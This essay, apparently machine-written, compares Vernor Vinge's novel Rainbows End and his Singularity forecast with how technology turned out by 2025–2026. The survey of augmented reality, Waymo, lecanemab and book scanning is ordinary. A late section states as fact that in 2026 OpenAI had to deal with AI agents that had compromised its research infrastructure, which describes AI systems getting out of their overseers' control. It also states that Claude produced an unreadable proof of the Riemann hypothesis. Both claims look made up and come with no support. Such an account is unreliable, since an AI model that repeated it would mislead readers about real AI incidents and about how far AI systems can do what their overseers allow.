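Vinge also made predictions in his novel *Rainbows End* (2006), which is set in San Diego in 2025. They are more detailed than the essay's, and their date has already passed. The main character, Robert Gu, recovers from Alzheimer's disease and goes back to high school because the world has changed so much during his illness that he can't function in it.

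Readers had good reason to take the novel's setting seriously, even though a novelist doesn't have to believe in his setting. In 2004, IEEE Spectrum printed a story that Vinge had adapted from the unfinished novel, followed by an article for engineers about the technologies in it. In 2006, Stewart Brand, the founder of the *Whole Earth Catalog*, asked in MIT Technology Review's *Vinge's Singular Vision* whether the book would influence how those technologies developed.

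Vinge's boldest prediction was that computer images would cover everything people saw. His characters use contact lenses and computerised clothes instead of phones and screens. In an example from Metavert's *Rainbows End*, one person looks at a building and sees a Gothic cathedral, another sees a Japanese garden, and a third sees bare concrete.

Reviewers' opinions of this prediction of augmented reality changed with the products on sale. Around 2013, when Google had just introduced its Glass headset, a review titled *Rainbows End* called 2025 a totally realistic date for wearable computing. In 2015, after Google stopped selling Glass to the public, computer scientist Daniel Lemire's *Revisiting Vernor Vinge's "predictions" for 2025* found nothing close to what the novel described. In July 2016, less than two weeks after the release of the phone game Pokémon Go, Lemire wrote that augmented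 reality was becoming mainstream.

The technology did not become mainstream by Vinge's date. *Imagining the Far-Future Year of 2025*, a blog post from December 2025, concluded that it existed but that everyday life didn't depend on it, and guessed that the real world might look like the novel by the 2040s or 2050s. The best product that autumn was a $799 pair of Meta glasses with a small display in one lens.

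The novel's prediction of driverless cars was more accurate. In it, a car drops off its passenger and leaves to pick up somebody else. In March 2024 the science-fiction blog post *A Tribute to Vernor Vinge* listed driverless cars among the predictions yet to come true. This was too harsh even then, because Waymo was already carrying paying passengers in Phoenix and San Francisco with nobody at the wheel. By spring 2025 it was giving about 250,000 rides a week in four urban areas, though not in San Diego, where Vinge set the prediction.

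Alzheimer's, a degenerative brain disease like the one that killed Vinge, still has no cure. Progress has been more gradual than Lemire suggested in 2015, when he wrote that such problems tend to be binary, with no effective treatment one day and an effective one the next. In a trial, the drug lecanemab, which American regulators fully approved in 2023, slowed patients' decline by about 27% over 18 months, but it does not restore anything they have lost.

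The prediction about books came true in a way that few reviewers expected. Much of the novel's plot concerns a project that shreds a university library to scan it. Brand remarked in 2006 that the real Google was more careful with books. By 2015 Lemire thought Vinge had been too pessimistic about the pace of scanning, since Google planned to have digitised most of the world's books by 2020. By 2019 Google had scanned about 40 million, less than a third of the 130 million it believed to exist. In June 2025 an American court ruling revealed that Anthropic had bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings, scanned the pages and thrown the paper away, to obtain text for training Claude. The method was the one in the novel, but Anthropic used ordinary purchased copies rather than a library's collection.

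Lemire had also wondered whether AI would ever dig through all those old books and report back coherently, and answered "Maybe". Language models could do this by 2025, which affects the novel's main prediction about work. Vinge's schools teach "Search and Analysis", the skill of finding the right experts and combining what they know, and he calls it the heart of the economy. In the novel, national security depends on swarms of human analysts who can sift a thousand theories at once. One reader asks in notes titled *Rainbow's End* (2024) whether language models might be part of the search engine this would need, one that answers "How?" instead of "What?". They did become part of it, but they also began to do the combining themselves, a job Vinge had given to people.

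The economics writer Noah Smith, in *Go read some Vernor Vinge*, sees language models anticipated in the novel's mysterious AI, which takes the form of a rabbit and emerges from the internet. The resemblance is loose, because language models were built deliberately by companies and trained on text from the internet, rather than emerging on their own.

The novel also made safer predictions. *A Tribute to Vernor Vinge* credits Vinge with predicting small payments for casual work, widespread wireless broadband, and hackers who track people through their devices. All three came true, and he wrote the novel before the first iPhone. But small payments for casual work had already begun, since Amazon opened Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for tiny paid tasks, in 2005. His darkest prediction, that weapons of mass destruction would become cheap enough for cults and small criminal gangs to acquire, had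 not come true by 2025.

*Imagining the Far-Future Year of 2025* concludes that Vinge mostly foresaw the right changes but expected them a little too soon. The novel is weak evidence that superhuman intelligence will also arrive late, after 2030, because not all of his predictions were too early. He was too early with lenses and medicine, which require new physical devices or an understanding of disease, but too late with machines that can read, write and analyse. The forecast for 2030 depends more on those machines.

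### The verdicts after two more years

Few people have returned to Vinge's forecast since 2024. In October 2026, Quiggin declared the Singularity postponed, but he was answering Ray Kurzweil and mentioned Vinge only as someone who had popularized the idea.

Popular Science's phrase "almost to the exact year" now looks premature. METR later estimated GPT-4's time horizon at about five minutes, compared with up to 27 hours for the public models of late 2026. A model that failed half the time at five-minute software tasks was not close to surpassing humans at everything, however well it conversed. The view the magazine attributed to critics, that general AI might be completely impossible, has aged worst. In November 2026, even Quiggin, a sceptic, treated superintelligent agents as a real possibility.

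In his 2024 essay *Vico's Singularity*, the political scientist Henry Farrell criticised Vinge's argument but not his date. He traced both sides of Silicon Valley's dispute about AI to the 1993 paper: people who fear that uncontrollable machines will crush humanity, and people who expect humans improved by AI to spread through the cosmos. Farrell thought both were badly misled. He argued that AI systems had no will of their own and were unlikely to acquire one soon. In his view, people would never fully understand these systems, but nobody fully understands markets, bureaucracies or democracies either, and people manage those by moderating them and setting one against another.

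Later events support the second half of his argument better than the first. When Claude produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that nobody could read, mathematicians checked it with several independent programs, which is much like setting one system against another. But in 2026 OpenAI had to deal with agents that had compromised its research infrastructure. Whether or not the agents' behavior counts as having a will, it is closer to pursuing a goal than anything a market does.

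Several obituaries raised the question of Vinge's influence on the people building AI. Andrew Liptak's *RIP Vernor Vinge* quotes the scholar Gerry Canavan, who wrote that the Singularity had great currency among technology investors such as Peter Thiel and Elon Musk. If investors funded AI partly because they had read Vinge or his followers, the forecast coming true would be weaker evidence of his foresight, because he would have helped cause the outcome.

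*Rainbows End* suggests that this influence has limits. Enthusiastic readers can decide what to work on and how much to spend, but they can't make a technology work on schedule. According to Templeton, the leaders of the Google Glass project gave copies of the novel to their team, and the computer scientist Ken Perlin wrote that reading it changed the course of his research. Augmented reality still missed Vinge's date by a wide margin.

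The most careful restatement of the forecast came from a commenter on *Vernor Vinge, who coined the term technological singularity*, who did not expect the event to become "publicly and visibly known" before June 2024 or after about 2029. The commenter also recalled, mistakenly, that Vinge's dates had slipped between 1993 and 2005. Vinge was still giving the dates as 2005 and 2030 in 2007.

The commenter contrasted this window with a much more exact date, Friday 13 November 2026, and found that one "a bit much". It comes from a 1960 paper by Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, who fitted a curve to the world's past population (not its economic output, as the comment has it):

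population = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − year)^0.99

As the year approaches 2026.87, the formula's denominator approaches zero and the predicted population grows without limit. The curve gives about 2.8 billion people for 1960, close to the true figure of 3 billion, but 17 billion for 2016, when there were about 7.5 billion. Birth rates had fallen, and growth no longer followed the curve. When the predicted Friday came, about 8.3 billion people were alive. Vinge also extrapolated a trend, but computers kept improving, and he gave a 25-year range rather than a single date.

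The words "publicly and visibly known" add a condition to Vinge's forecast. His own version would come true as soon as a company created a superhuman mind, even in secret. Under the commenter's version, the company would also have to reveal the mind, or its effects would have to become obvious, before the end of 2029. A mind created in secret in December 2030 would fulfil Vinge's forecast, though nobody outside the company could confirm that until later.
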